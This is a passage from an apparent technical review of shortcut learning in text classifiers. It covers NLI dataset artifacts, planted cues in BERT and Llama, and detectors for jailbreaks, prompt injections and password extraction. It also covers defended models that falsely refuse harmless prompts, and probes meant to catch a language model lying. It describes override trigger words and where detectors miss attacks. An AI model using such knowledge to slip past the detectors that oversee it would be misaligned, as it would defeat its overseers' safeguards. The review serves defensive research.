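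The condition also gives a reason to distrust large datasets. As Ravuru and Srivastava recount, Gardner and colleagues showed that consistent biases among annotators become more pronounced as a dataset grows. Suppose 40% of a word's occurrences are in contradictions, instead of the expected 33%. After 100 occurrences, the excess is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. After 10,000, it is 14 standard errors, a clear pattern that a model can learn.

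Jacob Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that correlation is a poor guide to what a model should ignore. A word can correlate with the label even though inserting or removing it would leave the right answer unchanged. Conversely, in the natural dataset above, adding "not" always reverses the verdict, but "not" is uncorrelated with the verdict because 5% of all reviews are favourable with "not" and 5% are unfavourable with it. Eisenstein points out that nearly every word in real data will correlate with the label to some degree, so someone who knows the subject must decide which correlations are dangerous.

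Nitish Joshi and colleagues (2022) drew a related distinction in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* Some features, such as punctuation in a review, are irrelevant to the label, and a model should ignore them. Others, such as negation words, are relevant, but their effect depends on the rest of the sentence. A model needs them to predict the label correctly, so training it to ignore them would be a mistake.

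Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) that balancing single words is not enough, because more powerful models find ever smaller correlations, but that balancing larger combinations eventually leaves nothing to learn. In the tiny language, a dataset balanced for pairs of words would have to label "not good" favourable half the time. They also warn that balancing discards common sense and knowledge of the world. The network that had learned that experts are sentient would lose that advantage under Gardner's condition.

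Even single words pose practical difficulties. Gururangan and colleagues noted that if developers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word will occur mostly in the other two classes and become a cue for them. They preferred to balance such features across labels rather than remove them, which is close to Gardner's condition.

Gardner's condition is useful for building a test of whether models combine words correctly, but it is too strict as a definition of a harmful shortcut. It would count the word "good" in a review as a harmful shortcut, just like a timestamp in a scam chat.

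Statistical tests for single words also flag many words that are associated with a label only by chance. Du and colleagues studied a Chinese dataset for deciding whether two questions have the same meaning. They called a word biased if it occurred in at least three training examples and at least 80% of those examples had the same label. They found that 27% of the vocabulary was biased and that 41% of the training examples contained a biased word. But if the labels were equally common, a word that occurred exactly three times would qualify by chance a quarter of the time.

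The models seem to have used some of these words anyway. The researchers estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around that input. Biased words were among the four largest contributors about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% on a third, much more often than randomly chosen words. Their effect on the answers was less consistent. On the third test set, the models chose "same meaning" far more often when a word associated with that label contributed most, but words associated with "different meaning" had no such effect.

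### Finding cues automatically

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's program for testing whether a classifier uses a pattern, also finds the patterns itself. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The program then counts how often each pattern occurs with each label, and repeats this on separate data. On MNLI it started with 5,000 pairs and 625 proposals. It removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172 patterns, and selected ten of them.

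| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall in the label's probability after removal | Models that used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
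| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The table shows five of the ten patterns. They include word overlap, length and negation, all of which people had found earlier, though the language model's training text may have described them.

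Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last pattern as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model, but this reading is doubtful. Removing the pattern changed the probability about as much as removing negation did, and in the expected direction, so the pattern must have failed the significance test. It occurred in only 1% of the contradictions, which may have been too few to detect its effect. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence, because three patterns that BERT used had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

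The effect of overlap is also uncertain. The rewriting model often has to change most of a sentence to leave the premise and hypothesis with no more than two words in common. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept their correct label, but a paraphrase can keep its label and still make the inference harder to recognise. The researchers also concede that removing several patterns at once can overstate the effect of each. The program cannot detect patterns of style or topic that no one can express as a line of code.

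In the sentiment experiment, the program found no pattern in use. The proposed patterns were mostly lists of words such as "stupid" or "brilliant". A rewrite that removes "stupid" but keeps the review negative has to express the criticism in other words. BERT's scores changed by an average of only 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.7 on another, so the model did not depend on those particular words.

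Correcting for the program's patterns during training also raised BERT's HANS accuracy from about 52% to 65%, while lowering its MNLI accuracy by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa reached 74% on HANS without any correction. It is about the same size as BERT but was pretrained on much more text, which suggests that pretraining can weaken the overlap shortcut. RoBERTa had no such advantage in detecting toxic comments, since its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 55.7%, about three points below BERT's.

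### Do generative classifiers resist shortcuts?

All the classifiers so far are discriminative, which means they learn to predict the label from the text. A generative classifier instead learns how probable a text is under each label, and chooses the label that makes the text most probable. Some researchers have suggested that this makes generative classifiers less prone to shortcuts, because they have to account for the whole input, not just one convenient feature. Most of the evidence for this came from images.

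The formula for the ideal detector gives no reason to expect this. A generative classifier uses the ratio of p(x | positive) to p(x | negative), which a discriminative detector also approaches when it minimises log loss. With unlimited data and perfect training, the two would make the same decisions and depend on the same cues, so any difference must come from imperfect learning.

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested whether generative classifiers do better than discriminative ones in practice. They first used artificial data containing a core number, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and several numbers that were noise. The two networks were almost the same size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) and were trained the same way. The discriminative network was consistently more accurate, overall and in the worst group. Extra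 noise reduced the generative network's accuracy to close to chance, because it had to model the noise as well. The discriminative model also did better when they compared two small transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT.

Kasa and colleagues then had a language model rewrite film reviews in Generation Z slang or in the style of Shakespeare. In the most extreme version, 90% of the favourable reviews were in slang and 90% of the unfavourable ones were Shakespearean. The worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and near zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They report that both had an overall accuracy of about 90%. The overall and worst-group figures cannot come from the same test if its styles were randomly assigned, because the four combinations of style and verdict would be about equally common, and a model that failed completely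 on one of them could get at most about 75% right.

The results on CivilComments allow a closer comparison, because the same GPT-2 network appears in two versions. The purely generative version puts the label before the comment and scores the comment once for each possible label. The "pseudo-generative" version reads the comment first and then predicts the label as the next word. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and its first three columns are for networks trained from scratch.

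| Classifier | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | With prior training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The 0.0% is not good evidence of a shortcut, because that model seems to have learned nothing about toxicity or identity terms. Its accuracy was 88.6% and its weighted F1 was 0.833, exactly what a program would score by calling every comment harmless, since 88.6% of the test comments were harmless. Low scores in the rest of the table may partly reflect missed toxic comments of every kind, as in other work on this dataset. Each text model was also trained only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

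The generative approach offered no protection against shortcut learning on the artificial data, which provide the clearest evidence. The text results are consistent with this, but the models compared there differ in several other ways. The pseudo-generative version scored better, which suggests that how a model makes its decision matters more than whether it has learned to generate text. Style affects almost every word, so a classifier that adds up the probabilities of all the words may let many small signs of style outweigh a few words of opinion.

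### Planted cues and larger models

Zhou and colleagues tested style and other cues on larger models. Besides "honestly" and the formal and casual styles, they added a random phrase from a list of 15 synonyms, such as "frankly speaking", or a sentence saying the author was writing from a certain country or city. The places in the test data were all new, so a model had to recognise countries and cities as categories. In another version, a language model rewrote the comments to imitate Shakespeare or Hemingway.

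The researchers also added topic cues to reviews that rated how a beer felt in the mouth. In one version, reviews with high ratings included a passage about the beer's smell, and reviews with low ratings included one about its appearance. In another, every review included a passage about smell whose rating matched the rating for feel.

They trained BERT and three of Meta's Llama language models on each version. The table shows macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes), first with the cue as in training and then with the pattern reversed. The first five rows are for comments labelled with one of four emotions.

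| Cue | BERT | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 83 → 35 | 76 → 44 | 68 → 57 | 71 → 49 |
| Synonyms of "honestly" | 83 → 49 | 66 → 57 | 75 → 73 | 77 → 57 |
| Country or city | 85 → 42 | 74 → 72 | 72 → 71 | 78 → 77 |
| Formal or casual | 81 → 31 | 71 → 35 | 75 → 40 | 74 → 42 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 64 → 19 | 57 → 26 | 50 → 16 | 57 → 20 |
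| Beer: smell or appearance | 79 → 66 | 74 → 73 | 78 → 76 | 72 → 70 |
| Beer: opinion of the smell | 91 → 69 | 80 → 77 | 79 → 70 | 67 → 44 |

The countries and cities barely affected the Llama models, though they lowered BERT's score by more than 40 points. But the Llama models' scores fell by 31 to 37 points when the researchers reversed a style cue. Larger and newer models were not reliably better. "Honestly" affected the 13-billion-parameter model less than the 7-billion one on this dataset, but on restaurant and other business reviews the larger model's score fell from 72 to 16, the largest drop for any Llama model. The paper does not mark that drop as statistically significant, so the result probably varied widely between training runs. Llama 3 was more sensitive than either Llama 2 model to opinions about a beer's smell. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may pick up subtle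 features more easily, including misleading ones.

These drops can result from rational use of the training data, in which "honestly" occurred in every excited comment and in no neutral one. An ideal classifier for those data would never call a comment with "honestly" neutral, so it would get every neutral and excited comment wrong once the pattern was reversed. BERT behaved roughly like such a classifier. The Llama models gave the word less weight than the training data justified, presumably because they had already learned from earlier training how people express excitement.

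Weaker cues had much less effect. The researchers estimated how much individual words contributed to BERT's scores on the business reviews. When "honestly" appeared in every five-star review, it contributed an average of 1.58 towards a five-star rating, while other words averaged close to zero. When they reduced its frequency to 80% of five-star reviews, and by the same proportion elsewhere, its contribution fell to 0.53. Natural cues are usually weaker still, so the experiment shows which kinds of cue a model can exploit but overstates the harm most of them would do.

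Methods designed to prevent shortcuts did not solve the problem either. A2R selects the sentences that matter for the label and classifies the text from those. It nearly eliminated the effect of the country and city sentences, which it could discard whole. On business reviews rewritten in different styles, it lost 32 to 36 points, more than BERT, because there was no separate sentence to discard. AFR retrains the last layer with extra weight on examples that the first model predicted poorly. With "honestly" in the emotion data, its score still fell by 45 points, compared with 48 for ordinary BERT.

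## Malicious-prompt detectors trained on pooled datasets

Developers who build products on large language models often place a detector in front of the model that blocks incoming text it classifies as malicious. Developers of these detectors tend to train them on pools of existing collections, some of which contain only attacks and others none. For SNLI and MNLI, by contrast, workers wrote examples of every class under the same instructions.

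The detectors screen for several kinds of text. A harmful request asks directly for restricted content, such as advice on obtaining firearms illegally. A jailbreak wraps such a request in a role-play or another pretext to get past the model's safety training. A prompt injection is meant to override the instructions that the developer or user gave the model. An indirect injection is a prompt injection placed in material the model is processing, such as an email. An extraction attack is meant to obtain hidden information, such as a password in the developer's instructions.

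Many attack collections come from competitions and research projects meant to gather attacks, so they contain few or no harmless texts, and developers have to find those elsewhere. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), by Fomin of the security company Zenity, examines a pool of this kind, with 18 datasets and 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets contain attempts to extract the same password. If they are counted as one, six of the 17 datasets are wholly malicious, five are wholly harmless and six are mixed. The five harmless datasets are four sets of questions and instructions, and one of 10,000 office emails from the energy company Enron.

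These collections differ in format as well as intent. Every text in Mosscap, one of the password collections, comes with the same instructions telling the model to guard the password "LIGHTHOUSE". Every text in LLMail, a collection of attacks by email, has the labels "Subject" and "Body". A detector could classify both datasets perfectly by recognising these formats, without learning to identify attacks, much as a grooming detector could use the conventions of a website.

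### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's main detector is a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The model processes the whole prompt, and the probe takes the 4,096 numbers that represent the model's internal state in its last layer at the end of the user's message. The probe is a logistic regression that turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the prompt is malicious.

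Fomin tested the probe in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled texts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so each dataset supplies both training and test examples. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation is a held-out-source test that trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every dataset. Researchers already used this procedure elsewhere in machine learning, but according to Fomin nobody had used it for detecting malicious prompts.

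| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leaving out one dataset | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two AUCs for the smallest model imply a gap of nearly 17 points, so one of its figures is probably slightly wrong.)

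For Llama, the probability that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a malicious one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUC can't be calculated for a dataset that is wholly malicious or wholly harmless, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets, which come from 17 different probes. If one probe generally gives lower scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even when each ranks its own texts well. The best threshold varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so part of the increase may come from such differences in score levels.

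Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids this problem. Six of the datasets have an official test set, which allows a comparison between a probe trained on data from the same source and one that was not.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
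| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 texts, but most of the differences are too large for that to matter.

When Fomin left the Enron emails out of the training data, the false-positive rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The rates for the other four harmless datasets, when left out, were between 0.4% and 7.6%. Enron supplied about a quarter of the texts in the wholly harmless datasets but more than 60% of the false alarms on them. Without Enron, most of the remaining training emails come from LLMail, which is wholly malicious, and BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections that is 95% malicious, so the classifier may have learned to treat email format as a sign of an attack. Fomin did not test this explanation.

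The other harmless datasets had an advantage because they resemble each other and share some prompts. A probe tested on one of them may have been trained on some of its texts. Fomin expects removing the duplicates to widen the gap.

Leaving out a dataset can also remove the probe's only examples of a kind of attack. Fomin measured this effect by leaving out whole categories of datasets. Accuracy on the two datasets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, was 71.1% when only the tested dataset was left out and 44.6% when both were, so training on each had helped the probe classify the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one more point. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also left out the other two collections of indirect injections. Training on some indirect injections evidently did little to help the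 probe detect others.

Datasets with the same kind of attack also gave very different results. The probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. Results also depended on the language model. InjecAgent contains attacks hidden in the output of software tools, and the probe detected 98.9% of them with Llama-3.1-8B but none with Qwen-3.5-2B. None of the wholly harmless datasets contains tool output, so the 98.9% does not show whether the probe would also flag harmless tool output.

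### Features that depend on one dataset

To test how easily a model can tell the datasets apart, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the source of each text. For this, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's internal state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. The list for Llama has 131,072 entries, called features, of which about 47 are nonzero at a time. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable concept, such as role-play or computer code.

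In cross-validation, the source classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 89.1% when it used Llama's original internal state instead of these features. A detector could therefore use dataset identity as a cue, and in the 11 datasets with only one class, that cue determines the label. But like a partial-input baseline, this result describes only the data and doesn't show whether a detector uses the cue.

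Fomin's next measure looks at the detector itself, in this case a logistic regression on the sparse features. Each feature has a coefficient, the weight it receives in the detector's score. Write w_j for the coefficient of feature j after training on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) for its coefficient after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is

r_j = minimum over datasets i of [ w_j^(−i) / w_j ]

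Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 4 in the full detector, 1 when Mosscap is left out, and at least 3 when any other single dataset is left out. Its retention is 0.25, because three quarters of its weight depended on Mosscap. A negative retention means that the feature becomes evidence for the opposite class when a dataset is left out.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. On Gemma the share was 44%. One Llama feature kept only 3% of its coefficient when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. It was active much more often in malicious texts than in harmless ones, so a developer who only counted how often features occur in each class would have trusted it.

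The 28% depends heavily on the cutoff, falling to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rising to 56% with one of 0.7. Retention also cannot distinguish an accident of data collection from a real sign of an attack that occurs in only one dataset. Six of the 14 features depended on Mosscap. Without Mosscap, the pool has only 114 attempts to extract a password, so even a feature that recognised such attempts perfectly would probably lose much of its coefficient. When two features carry similar information, a small change in the data can also move weight from one to the other with little effect on the detector's decisions.

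### Do these features cause the gap?

Several of Fomin's results do not fit the simplest explanation of the lower scores, which is that the detector learns to recognise wholly malicious and wholly harmless datasets and fails on prompts from a new one.

Accuracy on mixed datasets, which contain both malicious and harmless texts, is also much lower when the dataset is left out of training than in cross-validation. The gap was 25.4 points for Jayavibhav, even though half of its texts are malicious and recognising the dataset therefore does not help to predict the label. The average gap was 12.5 points over five mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA, which is almost wholly malicious. Mixed datasets may still have cues of their own, because their compilers also had to find harmless examples somewhere. Datasets may also differ in what they count as an attack, in which case a detector could fail on a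 new one without relying on any shortcut.

Removing the 14 marked features barely changed the average AUC on the held-out mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. (Fomin calls this the pooled AUC in the discussion but describes it as an average over datasets in the appendix.) Performance improved by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin suggests that other features compensated for the missing ones and concludes, "we therefore do not claim shortcuts cause the gap".

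This experiment does not rule out shortcuts either. The 14 features came from the top 50, but 43% of the top 200 had low retention, so dozens of similar features remained. The average also excludes the single-class datasets, so it would not reflect a change in false alarms on Enron.

A broader intervention had a larger effect, but it lowered average accuracy. Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's internal state that best identified the dataset and removed them from the representation of every text before training the detector. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. The effect ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail to a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset apparently also help to identify attacks. This is plausible if, for example, a dataset consists entirely of password extraction,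 because directions that encode that topic would also identify the dataset.

Fomin tried seven remedies in all, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in average accuracy on held-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Training the detector to make the dataset hard to recognise | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting texts by the inverse of the dataset's size | −1.0 |
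| Weighting texts by the inverse square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Removing 22 features with low retention (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came near to closing the gap, though Fomin did not search all possible settings. As with the grooming corpus, weighting cannot make up for missing examples. Group DRO and related methods would have the same problem with datasets that contain only malicious prompts.

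### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

Missed attacks and false alarms have different consequences, and an average over datasets does not show which has increased. People who ask how to ignore a compiler warning, or who write about computer security, use many of the same words as attackers. Whether a detector blocks their messages depends largely on how many similar texts its developers included among the harmless examples.

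Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a challenge set called NotInject to measure these false alarms. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini discarded words that seemed irrelevant, and three people with security expertise rated the rest. This left 113 trigger words, such as "ignore". GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. The model checked the sentences for attacks, and the researchers then reviewed them by hand.

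The InjecGuard paper compares several detectors, including InjecGuard itself, and two general-purpose language models on NotInject, on other harmless texts and on attacks.

| Detector | NotInject sentences accepted | Other harmless texts accepted | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
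| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| Llama 2 | 76.4% | 61.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu compare the first column with random guessing at 50%, but NotInject contains no attacks, so a program that accepted everything would score 100%. The first column therefore means little without the other two. PromptGuard flagged almost all of NotInject, but it also flagged nearly three quarters of the other harmless texts, so trigger words alone cannot explain its low score on NotInject.

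The results for ProtectAI are better evidence of a shortcut. It accepted 76.1% of NotInject sentences with one trigger word and only about 47% of those with two or three, compared with 86.2% of other harmless texts. The trigger words may not explain all of this decline, because the sentences with three trigger words include more technical questions and fewer everyday ones. Li and Liu also found that ProtectAI's attention weights were concentrated on the word "ignore" in one question about ignoring a warning in some code.

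### InjecGuard's training remedy

InjecGuard is a version of DeBERTa, a language model of the same family as BERT, trained on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections. Li and Liu first trained it on public datasets and some additional attacks, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or piece of a word cannot be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts that combined one, two or three of the flagged tokens, and the researchers added these hard negatives to the data and retrained the detector from the beginning. (Their list of training data includes only 762 such texts, probably because they filtered out the rest.)

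Before the remedy, the detector accepted 64.3% of NotInject and detected 76.0% of the attacks. Afterwards it accepted 87.3% and detected 77.4%. InjecGuard's average over the three columns of the table was 83.5%, 19.7 points above ProtectAI's. (The paper describes this as a 30.8% improvement, which is the relative gain.)

Adding positive examples had also increased false alarms. The researchers had earlier added 435 machine-written attacks to the training data to cover unusual formats such as spreadsheets and web addresses. Detection of attacks rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but acceptance of the harmless prompts in NotInject fell from 75.2% to 64.3%.

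Adding more hard negatives eventually made the detector miss more attacks. With 2,000 generated texts instead of 1,000, its acceptance of NotInject rose to 92.6%, but it detected only 71.1% of the attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on their benchmarks, which included NotInject, so the published scores are probably a little too high.

They emphasise that the remedy does not require a dataset of known false alarms. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added training texts and the NotInject sentences, using the same prompt and the same plan of one, two or three required words, so the detector could have learned to recognise harmless sentences of this kind. On hard negatives from PINT, a benchmark by the security company Lakera, the remedy raised accuracy from 87.9% to 91.2%, removing about 27% of the errors, compared with 64% on NotInject.

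### Does the gain carry over to other people's prompts?

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested this kind of remedy, though not InjecGuard itself, on harmless prompts from different sources. They trained three detectors on about 27,000 prompts: a linear classifier that counts words and word pairs, DeBERTa, and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). All three did well on ordinary test data, with F1 scores between 0.966 and 0.988.

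Their challenge set has 1,472 harmless prompts. The researchers' project produced 600 of these for it, in eight groups such as security education, guardrail design and fiction. The other 872 are prompts from three public collections of conversations and instructions that mentioned topics such as security, instructions or prompt design. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 prompts and agreed on whether 199 of them were harmless. The first annotator had doubts about three, so wrong labels can explain at most a small part of the false alarms.

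Shire and Kim added 419 hard negatives and retrained the two neural detectors. These negatives were written the same way as the 600 test prompts but did not overlap with them. The table shows false-positive rates averaged over five training runs.

| Detector | Harmless prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
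| DistilBERT | Written for the benchmark | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | From public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Adding prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts, but hardly changed DeBERTa's false alarms on prompts from other sources. DistilBERT's false alarm rate on prompts from other sources fell by seven points, which could be due to chance variation between training runs. A developer who tested only on the 600 written prompts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Changing the number of added prompts from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference.

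This makes it doubtful that InjecGuard's score on NotInject would hold for real users' prompts, but does not rule it out, because InjecGuard's added texts were more numerous and targeted words that the detector itself had flagged. Shire and Kim also did not try adding prompts from the public collections, the closest equivalent to matched negatives.

### What sets off the false alarms

Moving the threshold could not solve the problem. DeBERTa gave about a third of the 1,472 harmless prompts at least a 0.9 probability of being attacks. Shire and Kim found that no detector, in any training run, had a threshold at which it flagged at most 10% of the public prompts and still had an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary data.

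In the linear classifier, "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" had some of the largest weights towards classifying a prompt as an attack. The classifier assigned a 0.85 probability of attack to a request for help writing a system prompt (the developer's instructions to a model) that resists manipulation. Words associated with overriding instructions also occurred in 22.7% of the public harmless prompts. This is direct evidence only about the linear classifier, because the researchers did not examine the neural networks in the same way.

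DeBERTa also flagged public prompts more often when they told a model to play a role, imagine a situation or run something (59.1%, compared with 24.7% of the others). A prompt's source had a smaller, separate effect. The false-positive rate was 37.0% for LMSYS, a collection of chats with language models, 18.3% for OpenAssistant and 4.7% for Dolly. The training data included paraphrased harmless examples from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS. The detector may accept prompts from familiar sources more readily, but the collections also differ in content, and only retraining without OpenAssistant or Dolly would separate these explanations.

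The paraphrasing could have introduced another cue. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten every harmless training prompt taken from a public corpus, while about half of the attacks came from public attack collections, apparently in their original wording. A detector might therefore learn to treat unedited text as suspicious. The low rate on Dolly is evidence against this being the main cause, as is a test in which DistilBERT flagged only 0.2% of harmless medical texts. In the same test, however, it flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts.

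Even a low false-positive rate would be too high for most services. DeBERTa flagged about 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. Shire and Kim calculate that if one prompt in 1,000 were an injection, only 7% of DeBERTa's alarms would be correct, because harmless prompts would far outnumber injections, as in the example of rare grooming chats.

### Hard negatives for email

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) reports that the same remedy had an even larger effect on NotInject. Its linear classifier, trained on LLMail and BIPIA to protect assistants that read and send email, flagged 65.2% of the NotInject sentences. Adding NotInject examples to the training data reduced this to 0.6%.

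This test is less demanding than Li and Liu's because the added examples came from the challenge set. The two percentages correspond to 221 and 2 of all 339 sentences, so some of the test sentences may have been in the training data. The result shows that the classifier could learn to accept the NotInject sentences, but not that it would accept other emails that discuss security or contain instructions.

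On BIPIA, the F1 score fell from 0.770 to 0.730 after the change, while the AUC rose slightly, from 0.899 to 0.904. The classifier therefore ranked attacks above harmless texts as well as before, and F1 probably fell because the classifier's scores shifted relative to the threshold. A new threshold might recover the loss, though it could not fix the false alarms in *PIDS-Bench*.

### When the language model is the detector

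Some developers do without a separate detector and train the language model itself to reject attacks, again with examples labelled harmless or malicious. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, used controlled diagnostic datasets to test several such defences on two language models. They found that the defended models often rejected harmless requests because of three surface features:

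- **Position:** when a harmless task came later in the prompt, the rejection rate rose from below 10% to as much as 90%.
- **Trigger words:** inserting a single token that is common in attacks increased false refusals by up to 50%.
- **Topic:** on subjects outside the training data, accuracy dropped by up to 40%.

The trigger-word test changes the input directly, and the position test concerns where a task appears in the prompt rather than its content, so both results are evidence of shortcuts. The drop on new topics is harder to interpret because additional training can also weaken a model's general abilities. All three figures are maximums, and typical effects may be much smaller.

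A language model without such training can also judge prompts, but its decisions depend heavily on its instructions. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using four different sets of instructions. With the plainest instructions, it detected 11% of the indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of the harmless texts. When the instructions told it to act as a security analyst, it detected 93% of the injections but flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts, including 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. Fomin's probe detected 68.2% of the injections and flagged 3.4% of the harmless texts, even though it had not been trained on the datasets used to test it.

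## Lie detectors trained on a language model's activations

Researchers also train probes on a language model's answers to detect when it is lying. By a common definition, a model lies if it states something it believes to be false, although researchers disagree about what it means for a language model to believe something. A lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words, so the text alone is not always enough to distinguish them. Researchers hope to tell from the activations whether the model has information that contradicts its answer.

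To train such a probe, researchers collect honest and dishonest answers. Either the model writes the answers, or the researchers insert them as if the model had written them. As with the probes for malicious prompts, the researchers then train a logistic regression to separate the two classes using the model's activations at one or many tokens.

The honest answers are the negative class, and anything else that distinguishes them from the dishonest ones can become a cue.

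### What the training examples contrast

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one of the best-known probes on instruction pairs, a method described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The model processes the same statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers discard the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the rest of the sentence.

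Both classes contain the same statements, so the words of the statement cancel out of the formula for the ideal detector, which then depends only on the instruction. The positive class need not contain any false statements. The probe may learn to recognise an intention to deceive, or only to recognise that the prompt mentioned deception.

Other researchers train probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, for example about which country a city is in. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that an early probe of this kind misclassified negated versions of its training statements. Some later training sets include both statements and their negations.

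Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined three cues that can accompany truth in the detectors' training data. The first is likelihood, because developers train models to be honest, which tends to make true answers more probable. The second is agreement with the beliefs of the persona the model has adopted, because those beliefs never differ from the ordinary assistant's in the usual training sets. The third is compliance with the prompt, because a false answer to a request for a fact also breaks the instruction.

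### Answers in character

The researchers first tested whether probes could detect falsehoods when a model plays someone with false beliefs. Their 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Three language models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as the ordinary assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 answers. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona answered wrongly.

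In this dataset, all the false answers follow a persona prompt and all the true ones follow the assistant prompt, so a detector could get every label right from the prompt alone. The researchers therefore made a second version in which true and false answers both follow the persona prompt.

They also built three challenge sets in which truth runs against one of the suspected cues:

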